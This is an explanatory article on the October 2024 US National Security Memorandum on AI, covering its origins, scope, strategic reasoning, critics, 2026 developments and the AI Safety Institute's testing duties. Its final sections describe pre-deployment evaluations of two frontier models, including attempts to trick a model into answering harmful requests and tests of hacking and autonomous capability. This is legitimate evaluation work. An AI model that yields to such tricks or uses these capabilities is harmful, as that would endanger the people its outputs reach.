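# The October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI and its international aims

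## What the memorandum was and how it came about

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. In it he told US defence, intelligence and civilian agencies how to support American AI development, how to use AI in their own security work, and what to seek from other countries. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet from the same day, called it the first national security memorandum on AI. President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced it, along with its associated guidance, on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

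### A directive to agencies

American presidents since Harry Truman have given their security officials written orders of this kind, under names that vary by administration. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, but it must rest on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or by delegation from Congress. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service primer, explained that the document's label matters little. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sees no difference in legal effect between an executive order and a presidential directive under another name. A valid directive binds the officials who receive it and does not lapse when the president who signed it leaves office.

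NSM-25 bound nobody outside the government, and an agency that missed a deadline answered only to the president. Section 8 of Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024) contains the standard proviso that the document creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. If an agency used an untested AI tool and wrongly flagged a traveller at the border, for example, the traveller could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but could not win by showing that the agency had ignored the memorandum.

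The memorandum placed no duties on AI companies either, and the safety testing of their models stayed voluntary. On a White House press call the evening before the release, a reporter asked whether the administration would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into firm ones. A senior official replied that the administration was still discussing proposals for regulation with Congress, and that the memorandum focused on the government's commitments about its own use of AI. Biden also made every task subject to available funds, so an agency without a budget for a new testing programme had to find the money elsewhere or wait for Congress.

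The instrument's other weakness was that a successor could cancel it. As Richards noted, a new president can normally revoke an earlier president's order at once, without consulting Congress or the courts. For example, in 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that nobody could force them to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the rule in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can prevent such reversals by writing an order's terms into statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia. It had not done so for NSM-25, and Trump ended the memorandum with a single sentence.

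### The gap it had to fill

When the memorandum was released, no federal statute regulated AI directly, so presidents had made most AI policy by order, according to *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo*, a podcast recorded the next day (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024). Biden's broadest order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, divided the government's own use of AI between two sets of rules.

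Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, which also sets management rules for agencies, to write the first set of rules, specifying minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Under subsection 10.1(i), OMB's rules did not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, roughly a computer system for intelligence or military work. A separate memorandum would cover those systems. Under subsection 4.8, the National Security Adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to run an interagency process and give the president a draft.

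Subsection 4.8 also required the draft, at a minimum, to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. The draft also had to direct continued action against adversaries' use of AI in ways that threatened the United States or its allies.

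The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) finished its half first, publishing its rules on 28 March 2024 as Memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The draft had drawn 208 written submissions, and a number of commenters criticized the exclusion of national security systems. They feared that an agency could cite a trivial security purpose to exempt a policing or immigration tool from the rules. Others asked how the rules would treat systems with both a security function and an ordinary one, and some wanted no exemption at all for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

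The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), correctly, that the executive order left it no room to cover these systems. It added that agencies should not designate a national security system lightly, since federal law limits the grounds for doing so and attaches strict cybersecurity controls. This second answer is less convincing. The controls may discourage an agency from relabelling an ordinary system, but they protect the system against intruders, while the commenters were worried about the people the agency would use it on.

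### The civil society letter and the year of drafting

After OMB settled its rules, attention moved to the memorandum, which would cover what those rules left out. The Brennan Center for Justice, the American Civil Liberties Union, ten other organisations and three individual experts wrote to the officials in charge of the draft, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan and deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed. The signatories argued that the public knew little about the AI already in use at the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the CIA, even though agencies wanted AI to inform decisions about whom to watch, search at the border, put on a watchlist and even kill. They added that many of the programmes behind those decisions had never been meaningfully tested to see whether they worked, with or without AI.

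They wanted M-24-10 as the baseline, so that labelling a system as national security would not mean weaker testing. They also wanted the government to disclose which systems the memorandum covered, report regularly to Congress, and let agencies skip safeguards only where strictly necessary and for a limited time. They listed uses to ban outright or restrict heavily, including mass surveillance, the selection of targets for attack, emotion recognition, predictive policing and immigration enforcement. They wrote that agencies should not "grade [their] own homework" and urged the administration to work with Congress on an outside overseer, either a stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (an independent federal watchdog) or a similar new body.

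They got much of what they asked for on the baseline, but very little on outside oversight. Biden ordered officials to keep the security rules as consistent with M-24-10 as was feasible and to publish them. However, the agencies' yearly inventories of their riskier AI uses went to agency heads and the National Security Adviser, all within the executive branch, and the public text did not require any reporting to Congress.

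The drafting took about a year. The National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, delivered the memorandum to Biden in line with the July deadline, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. He signed it three months later. Officials gave no public reason for the interval. Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University and the guest on the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, thought it was due to the breadth of the package. Officials said on the press call that, alongside the policy work, a group of government lawyers was checking compliance with existing law and working through new legal questions. Sullivan presented the memorandum on 24 October at the National Defense University in Washington to military and intelligence staff who would have to carry it out.

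### The text, the annex and the framework

The public text had eight sections. Sections 1 and 2 gave the policy and the objectives, and sections 6 to 8 dealt with coordination, definitions and legal provisos. Most of the orders sat in between, with one section for each objective:

1. The United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Section 3 covered skilled immigration, computing power, protection against foreign spying, and the testing of new models by the AI Safety Institute, a body within the Commerce Department.
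2. The government must harness powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards. Section 4 covered hiring, purchasing, joint development with allies, and risk management.
3. The government must keep building a stable and responsible framework for international AI governance. Section 5 covered this.

Biden listed the objectives side by side but assigned far more work to some than to others. Sections 3 and 4 contained dozens of tasks, many due within a set number of days, while section 5 contained only an instruction to the State Department to produce a strategy within 120 days. The memorandum's international aims were spread across these sections, with provisions on foreign espionage in section 3 and on allies in section 4.

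The memorandum also went well beyond the original instructions in subsection 4.8. It covered visas, permits for power lines and the Commerce Department's testing of commercial models, none of which the subsection mentioned. It had begun as a supplement to OMB's rules and became a general strategy for AI and national security.

A classified annex accompanied the public text. Officials on the press call said it dealt primarily with threats from adversaries. Gavoor, who had not seen it, understood that it concerned export controls. Both descriptions could be accurate, but nobody without a clearance can check, so any public judgement of the memorandum's policy towards rivals is based on incomplete evidence.

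Another companion document, the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security", was public and set out detailed rules on which uses of AI agencies had to avoid or control. The framework covered all AI, while the memorandum concentrated on the most advanced models. Keeping the rules in a separate document made them easier to change, because the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a group of second-ranking officials from the security departments, could approve and revise the framework, whereas changing the memorandum required a new presidential decision. Officials on the call expected to update the framework continuously as agencies ran into problems.

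A committee could change the framework's rules quickly, which created a risk that it would loosen them. Biden limited that risk by listing in the memorandum what the framework "and any successor document" had to contain, including a set of prohibited uses, minimum safeguards for high-impact uses and a Chief AI Officer in each agency. The committee could rewrite the details but had no authority to drop those elements.

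### Addressees and audiences

Biden addressed the memorandum to 26 officials, including the secretaries of State, Defense, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The 26 also included officials who would not usually receive a military directive, such as the head of the National Science Foundation, the administrator of the foreign aid agency USAID and the ambassador to the United Nations.

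Security directives are often secret, and Biden could have kept this one inside the government. He published most of it because he wanted outsiders to read it too. Maher Bitar of the National Security Council staff had said in June 2024 that it would speak to "many audiences at once". In CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, identified four:

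- Federal agencies and their staff, who received the orders.
- American AI companies, which could learn what the government wanted from them and what it would do for them.
- Allies, some of whom had found Washington's public reasons for its 2022 controls on chip exports to China incomplete, and who now had a fuller account of why it cared so much about advanced AI.
- Adversaries and competitors, above all China, although the public text never named it.

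Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had inspired the memorandum. One such paper was NSC-68 of 1950, in which President Truman's advisers recommended a massive build-up of nuclear and conventional arms. Allen and Goldston thought the comparison was imperfect, since Biden was not proposing an arms build-up, but useful as a sign of how much weight the administration put on the memorandum.

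### The terms that fixed its scope

The definition of "national security system" determined whether an agency had to follow the security rules or OMB's. US statute defines it as an information system that an agency or its contractor uses for intelligence, for code-making and code-breaking related to national security, for the command of military forces, as an integral part of a weapon, or for other work critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems that handle classified information also count. The network a general uses to send orders to troops qualifies, for example, but the statute excludes systems for routine administration, such as the payroll software at the same base.

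A "covered agency" was any member of the intelligence community, or any other federal agency when it used AI as a component of a national security system. The second category excluded the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff. The CIA, as part of the intelligence community, was always a covered agency. The Commerce Department became one when its staff ran an AI tool on a classified network to study foreign chip factories, but OMB's rules applied when they put a chatbot on a public website. The same language model could therefore come under different rules within one agency, depending on its use. Commenters on OMB's draft had worried about this arrangement for mixed uses, and the memorandum left it in place.

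The orders on testing used a different term, "frontier AI model". The memorandum defined it as a general-purpose system that performed close to the best of its day, judged by well-established public benchmarks or by comparable tests of reasoning, science and overall ability. In October 2024 the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini qualified, but a spam filter did not, however accurate, because it does only one job. The definition set no fixed threshold of size, cost or computing power, so it could keep up with the technology without amendment, and a model that counted as frontier in 2024 would stop qualifying as better ones overtook it. However, borderline cases were unclear because the memorandum did not say how close to the best a model had to be.

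## The argument that AI leadership is a national security interest

Biden concentrated the memorandum on frontier models because he expected them to affect the balance of power between countries, and because he thought the United States could lose its lead in building them. The White House set out the reasoning in sections 1 to 3.1, and Sullivan gave a blunter version in his speech at the National Defense University. Together, the two texts make an argument in five steps:

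1. Frontier AI will shape military and intelligence power.
2. Private companies, rather than the government, lead its development.
3. The United States is ahead, but rivals could catch up.
4. A lead in models is worth little if rivals put theirs to use faster.
5. The government must therefore protect the lead and also adopt AI quickly itself.

The main orders correspond to these steps:

| Reason | Order | Who had to act | Deadline |
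|---|---|---|---|
| AI will shape security work | Consider large-scale AI when planning computing facilities | Defense, Energy, intelligence agencies | When building or renovating |
| Private companies lead | Assess the US private sector's advantage and the risks to it | National Economic Council | 180 days |
| Rivals could catch up | Help bring in foreign AI experts | State, Defense, Homeland Security | Ongoing |
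| Rivals could catch up | Explore faster visa processing | National Security Adviser | 90 days |
| Rivals could catch up | Study the market for AI talent | Council of Economic Advisers | 180 days |
| Rivals could catch up | Streamline permits for data centres and power supply | White House Chief of Staff's office | None |
| Slow adoption wastes the lead | Recommend changes to purchasing rules | Defense and intelligence working group | 210 days |
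| Slow adoption wastes the lead | Help agencies share general-purpose AI | Defense, Director of National Intelligence | Ongoing |

### How well the steps hold up

Sullivan used biology to show how much AI could change military and intelligence work. By 2018 scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes spending years on a single one. By 2022 Google DeepMind had used AI to predict the structures of almost every known protein, hundreds of millions of them. He asked his audience to imagine the same pace in rocketry, stealth or nuclear physics. The example does not show that those fields will move as fast. DeepMind's system learned from a large public archive of known structures, while weapons researchers have less data, keep much of it secret, and must build and test what they design.

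Sullivan said nobody knew how far AI would go. Some experts he had met expected exponential growth within the decade. Others expected a plateau, in which case applying existing models would matter most. He wanted a policy that suited either outcome. Faster adoption does, since agencies gain from good models whether or not better ones follow. The case for building a vast number of data centres and power plants depends more on growth. In section 1, the White House leaned towards growth, arguing that the forces behind recent progress, such as better algorithms and rising investment, showed little sign of weakening.

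The second step, that private companies lead, is the least disputed. The government had paid for much of the early work on nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, but companies drove most of the AI progress of the previous decade. Vivek Chilukuri was one of several researchers who annotated the memorandum in *Noteworthy* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He pointed out that frontier AI differs from the Manhattan Project, which the government ran, and from the arms industry, where the government is the main customer. AI companies sell mostly to other companies and to foreign governments, so Washington cannot steer them through its budget alone.

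Later evidence supports the claim that rivals could catch up. In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that China had been catching up in generative AI, which produces text, images and code, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). It is less clear that the memorandum's orders could have prevented this. Paul Scharre of CNAS thought Chinese developers were close behind because companies were releasing many capable models for anyone to download and build on. The memorandum's efforts to ease visas and speed up permits in the United States would not change that.

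Scharre also wrote that if the best American laboratories were 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, but the Pentagon was five to ten years behind American companies in adopting AI, the lead meant little. On his figures, if an American laboratory released a model in January 2025, a Chinese laboratory would match it by January 2027, but the Pentagon would not be using it until 2030 at the earliest. Sullivan warned that America could "have the best team but lose because we didn't put it on the field". But the important comparison is between the two militaries, and neither man said how quickly China's adopts new software. If it is as slow as the Pentagon, an American lead in models still matters.

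### Orders on talent, computing and energy

Biden made it a national security priority to let foreigners with advanced AI skills enter and work in the United States. He told three departments to use every available legal power to bring such people in quickly, including specialists in chip design and production. Talks on visas were to cover extra staff and money for processing, and narrower criteria for security opinions, which are checks that a consulate requests from Washington before it issues certain visas. These checks can delay an engineer who already has a job offer.

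Scharre called the barriers to skilled immigration America's "biggest own-goal" in the AI competition. A president can speed up the existing immigration system, but larger changes require a law. Sullivan asked Congress to give more green cards to science and engineering graduates. Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS expected opposition from both parties because Biden gave specific orders for recruiting foreigners but only briefly mentioned developing talent at home, without ordering anything. She also noted that he required "appropriate vetting" without defining it. Officials therefore had to decide how to weigh a researcher's value against the risk of espionage, a risk Biden addressed in other provisions.

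Biden told the National Science Foundation to keep sharing computing power and data with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers through a pilot project, the National AI Research Resource. He gave the Energy Department 180 days to launch a pilot on federated AI, in which separate sites work on one model without putting all their data and machines in one place. He also told five departments and agencies to use their existing powers to invest in AI at home and abroad, and to work out whether they needed new powers.

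Data centres also need electricity. Sullivan said the country would risk falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. CSIS compared this with total American generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts, and estimated that at the upper end AI might use a quarter of the country's electricity. Janet Egan of CNAS warned that delays in permits and power supply were already pushing investment in data centres towards the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where energy is cheap and regulation is light.

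Biden's order on energy was modest compared with the need that Sullivan described. Biden told the Chief of Staff's office to "coordinate efforts" to streamline permits and incentives for data centres, power plants, transmission lines and fibre cables. CSIS noted that Congress and state and local governments hold much of the authority over budgets and permits, so the White House mostly had to rely on persuasion. Biden also required the work to fit his climate goals, and Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council, added in a White House statement that the government would keep household electricity costs low. These aims were reasonable, but together they narrowed the choice of power plants that could meet the demand quickly.

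Brainard's council had to produce the economic assessment. She attributed the American lead to innovative companies, skilled people, chip design, investment capital and abundant computing power, but said other technologies developed in the United States had moved abroad for lack of public support. The assessment was meant to identify where that might happen again and recommend remedies. Chilukuri welcomed it but wanted a permanent body for such comparisons, because the US government often discovered too late that it had fallen behind, as it had in 5G mobile networks. He also noted that any deadline after 20 January 2025, including the assessment's, depended on the next administration.

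### Orders on buying and sharing AI

Biden gave the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group then had to send recommendations to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which oversees the government's purchasing rules. Biden wanted faster purchases with safety checks still in place, objective measures of a system's security and trustworthiness, and a process simple enough for companies without experienced contracting teams to compete. The council only had to consider proposing the changes.

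Biden also wanted agencies to share systems. An older AI tool typically did one job, so each office bought its own. A frontier model can translate cables, write code and summarise reports for many offices at once. Because it also costs much more to train and run, Sullivan urged agencies to pool computing resources. Biden told the defence and intelligence chiefs to write guidance that would let agencies research, develop and buy such systems jointly, with controls on sensitive data.

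These were sensible targets, but CSIS noted that officials had long known about the barriers in hiring and purchasing and struggled to remove them. Trump accepted this part of Biden's argument. His 2026 replacement for the memorandum gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that security staff could use models as advanced as those available to the public.

### Whether safety rules speed adoption

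Sullivan argued that the memorandum's many safeguards support its push for speed, although the two seem to conflict. He said that "uncertainty breeds caution", meaning that officials who do not know whether a system is safe and reliable are slower to try it. He compared AI to the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster because they brought certainty, confidence and compatibility. CSIS added that staff in a large bureaucracy fear that using a new tool might break a rule they do not know about, so a clear list of banned uses and a known route to approval make adopting it less risky for their careers.

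The CSIS version is the more convincing of the two because, unlike the railway comparison, it does not depend on how good the safety tests are. An engineer can measure a train's stopping distance, but a language model that passes a thousand test questions may still fail on the next one. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that security agencies have little tolerance for such failures and that major reliability problems remained. Honest testing might therefore give officials more reasons to wait.

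Following the rules also takes time. An analyst can use an approved translation tool immediately, but anyone who wants AI to help decide who goes on a watchlist must first assess the risks and check the data. Biden tacitly accepted that safeguards could interfere with critical missions when he ordered agencies to create waivers for them. In *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, Just Security's collection of expert reactions, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that China would not observe American limits. He wanted officials to keep checking that the restrictions did not rule out useful security applications.

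Trump's officials took the opposite view to Sullivan's. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the replacement memorandum called NSM-25 outdated and said it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". It is hard to tell whether they were right, because no comparison isolates the effect of the rules. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI. By July, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). But the models had also improved since 2024, and Hegseth had made their use a priority, so fewer rules may explain only part of the growth.

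An incident in 2026 casts doubt on the idea that uncertainty makes officials cautious. During the war with Iran that spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), citing four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, reported that the intelligence was flawed. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, also drawing on CNN's account, reported that military aircraft were already in the air for the operation. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report.

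Experts told CNN that the government had no single standard for verifying what such tools produce. By Sullivan's reasoning, the lack of a standard should have made the analyst hesitate, but the analyst went ahead. The incident is still a strong argument for safety rules, though for a different reason than his. A rule requiring someone to check the cargo against the original documents would have slowed the report down by design.

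### Whether other countries benefit

The White House also claimed that American leadership was good for other countries. It argued in section 3 that this leadership helped "like-minded entities" jointly reduce the risks of misuse and accidents, prevent the unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism, and prioritize vital research. The claim resembles hegemonic stability theory, a theory in international relations that a dominant state supplies order, such as safe shipping routes or a stable currency, because it gains enough to make this worthwhile. Other states share the benefits, even if they contribute little.

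Writing in Just Security, Keith Dear, a former defence adviser to the British prime minister, also likened American leadership in AI to the nuclear umbrella, the promise to protect allies with American nuclear weapons. He much preferred American leadership to Chinese leadership, but he expected allies to give up far more for it than for nuclear protection, because very advanced AI would give Washington an advantage in every negotiation and American companies an advantage in every market. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS wrote that countries were already trying to reduce their dependence on the United States. US controls on chip exports had made some of them fear that Washington would decide alone who gets advanced AI, which encouraged them to build "sovereign AI". Their response is a problem for the White House's claim, since allies who trusted the United States to share the benefits would have less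 reason to pay for separate systems.

### Rosen on the language of winning

Sullivan ended his speech by promising that "we will win the competition for the 21st century". Brianna Rosen of Just Security and the University of Oxford, a former National Security Council official, objected that such language would not help build the cooperation with China and the rest of the world that global rules on AI would require. She also thought it lacked humility. She recalled a speech at the same university more than a decade earlier, when officials had likewise believed they could control new technologies without giving up basic values.

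Sullivan partly answered this in the same speech. He supported talks with China on AI risk and noted that China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. Rivals can agree on some dangers while still competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. However, Rosen's objection applies to the argument itself as well as to its wording. If a country's safety depends on deploying AI faster than its rivals, each side's progress gives the other a reason to hurry, and a government that fears losing will find it harder to agree to a limit that slows both. Sullivan did not explain how to avoid this.

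### Hendrix on dependence on a few companies

Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, drew a different conclusion from companies' lead in AI. In his view, the memorandum amounted to an admission that the government relied on a handful of them for any advantage it might have. He argued that the government could act as "a facilitator, a coordinator, and a customer", but that it did not control the technology and that Biden's governance boards did not change this.

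The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic supports him. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. When the two sides renegotiated their contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Trump told all agencies to stop using it within six months.

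The government could therefore punish its supplier, but it could not easily replace it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said connecting other models to classified systems took a lot of work. In September 2026 the Pentagon still listed Anthropic as a supply chain risk, although a federal judge had ruled the Pentagon's earlier punitive actions illegal, according to OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026).

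The Pentagon responded by finding more suppliers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Pentagon now depends less on any one company, but it still depends on the industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI's contracts also bar the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, described the government's position much as Hendrix had. In his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he wrote that the government buys a great deal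 of AI that it could neither build itself nor easily give up.

### Drexel on the weight given to frontier models

Bill Drexel of CNAS thought Biden had focused too heavily on frontier models. He wrote in Just Security that they were expensive and their returns for defence uncertain, while many of the most transformative military uses of AI so far had little to do with them. He wanted more support for other AI tools, which could still improve a lot. CSIS also observed that Biden had mostly ignored the AI of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition. Even Sullivan's protein example supports Drexel's case, since DeepMind's system was a specialised tool.

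Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began in 2017 with computer vision, software that finds objects in images, because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, told the Carnegie Endowment that Maven's first chief chose computer vision as a simple way to demonstrate the future of war. Maven's main software now combines data from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which weapons could strike them. According to CSIS, a US Army corps used it in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the most efficient targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of the more than 2,000 the earlier team had needed.

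Those gains came before the Pentagon added a frontier model, so Drexel was right about the record up to October 2024. The Pentagon added Claude to the system late that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and commanders can now ask for lists of targets of a given type, such as radar stations. Language models can also look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections and propose courses of action. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have struck before the system existed.

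Frontier models have also spread into office work. By September 2026, the Pentagon was opening ChatGPT and Grok to three million military and civilian staff, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reported that an AI agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut the time for one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another tool cut the time for a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

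The returns that Drexel called uncertain in 2024 had become substantial by 2026, and Biden's focus on frontier models looks better than it did. Drexel's case for balance is still good, though. The official estimated that the older technology brought the larger gain in targeting, and the language models in Maven rely on it to find the objects they reason about. The figures also measure only speed, and a fast system can still be wrong, as the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo was. They come mostly from the people who build or run the systems.

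## What the memorandum ordered the AI Safety Institute to do

Biden wanted the government to test the most powerful models before their public release, and in section 3.3 of the memorandum he gave most of that work to the AI Safety Institute (AISI). His administration had set up AISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. AISI had already announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On the White House press call, an official described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter". It defined the institute's place among the security agencies and gave it a list of tasks with deadlines.

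### The terms of the charter

Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary safety testing, both before and after a model's public release. A company with a new model could go to one office instead of dealing separately with cyber, health and weapons officials. Testing before release matters because the developer can still fix a problem quietly, whereas a fix may come too late once anyone can download the model.

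AISI had to build a lasting capability to run unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for "system autonomy", a model's ability to act without human direction. Where appropriate, the tests also had to cover risks to civil rights and liberties, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

If AISI or another agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI had to tell the developer and pass on any recommended remedy. The memorandum gave AISI no power to delay a release and included no procedure for cases where the developer disagreed.

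AISI also had no say over the government's own security systems. Under the companion framework, each agency had to evaluate the systems it wanted to use. For example, AISI might test whether a new model helped amateurs break into a power company's network, but if the Air Force wanted the same model to sort satellite images, the Air Force had to check its accuracy. AISI had no mandate to look for errors like the chatbot's misidentification of the Chinese ship's cargo in 2026.

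### Which agency tested for what

Biden divided the testing partly by subject and partly by secrecy:

| Danger | Who led | Type of test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy | AISI | Unclassified | Two models by 22 April 2025 |
| Cyberattacks | National Security Agency | Classified | Capability by 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Both | Capability by 21 February 2025, first evaluations by 22 April 2025 |
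| Biological and chemical weapons | Energy, Homeland Security and AISI | Classified (planned) | Roadmap by 22 May 2025, pilot facilities by 21 July 2025 |

The memorandum gave nuclear testing to the Energy Department mostly because of secrecy. A tester has to know the correct bomb design to grade a model's answer about it, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts that knowledge. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, already employs people who have it. Biden told the department to test models as their developers supplied them and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out hidden abilities. It had to finish its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model.

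The National Security Agency's AI Security Center and AISI both tested AI models' hacking abilities. AISI could use problems from public hacking competitions, while the agency could draw on its knowledge of foreign hackers' methods.

Classified biological and chemical tests were the least ready, so Biden asked for a plan before any testing. The plan had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. If a government secretly checks whether a model can help design a pathogen, another government that learns of it may suspect a weapons programme.

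Every agency that ran or paid for AI safety tests also had to share its findings with AISI within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. If the Energy Department tested whether a model gave dangerous answers about radioactive material, for example, this rule would cover the results.

Section 3.3 contained several further orders on biology and secrecy:

- Agencies building AI on biological and chemical data had 240 days to support safety tools, such as software that screens orders for synthetic DNA.
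- The National Science Foundation had 180 days to try to bring universities and scientific publishers together on voluntary rules for publishing risky biological models and data.
- White House offices had 540 days, until April 2026, to write guidance on biological and chemical research done on computers.
- Defence, energy and intelligence agencies had to consider AI's ability to recover information from redacted documents when they updated their rules on declassification.

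### AISI's own tasks

The institute itself had four dated tasks, according to the text of the White House memorandum:

- **Test models.** By 22 April 2025, AISI had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to measure whether a model could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the building of other models that could do these things.
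- **Write guidance.** By the same date, it had to tell developers how to measure dangerous capabilities, prevent misuse, check that their safeguards worked, and manage risk from early development to release. The guidance also had to cover harms to society, such as using a model to harass or impersonate someone.
- **Choose benchmarks.** Also by 22 April 2025, it had to develop or recommend standard tests of ability in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning.
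- **Report to the president.** By 21 July 2025, and at least once a year after that, it had to summarise its findings, say whether any model had needed fixes and whether they had worked, and judge how good the testing methods were.

The first task required AISI only to "pursue" the tests, "subject to private sector cooperation", so it could comply by asking two companies for access even if both refused. AISI was to send the yearly report to the president through the National Security Adviser, with copies to other agencies where appropriate, but Biden did not require the institute to publish it.

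### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, AISI published results for two models it had tested jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic released the first, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 October, two days before Biden signed the memorandum. OpenAI released the second, o1, on 5 December. The Sonnet test showed that AISI could do this work without a formal mandate, but on a strict reading only the o1 test counted towards the required two, because the Sonnet test was finished before the memorandum was signed.

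US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the four methods the institutes used. They asked the model questions, gave it tasks to complete with software tools, had scientists examine its work, and tried to trick it into answering harmful requests. They left out the last method when they tested o1.

For the tasks with tools, the testers turned the model into an agent, a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal. Their software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the output. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Before running the full set, staff ran trial versions, checked the records for faults that might hold the model back, and adjusted their prompts, according to the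 technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The main scores were as follows. Each model appears beside the best result among the other models in the same round of testing.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
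| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

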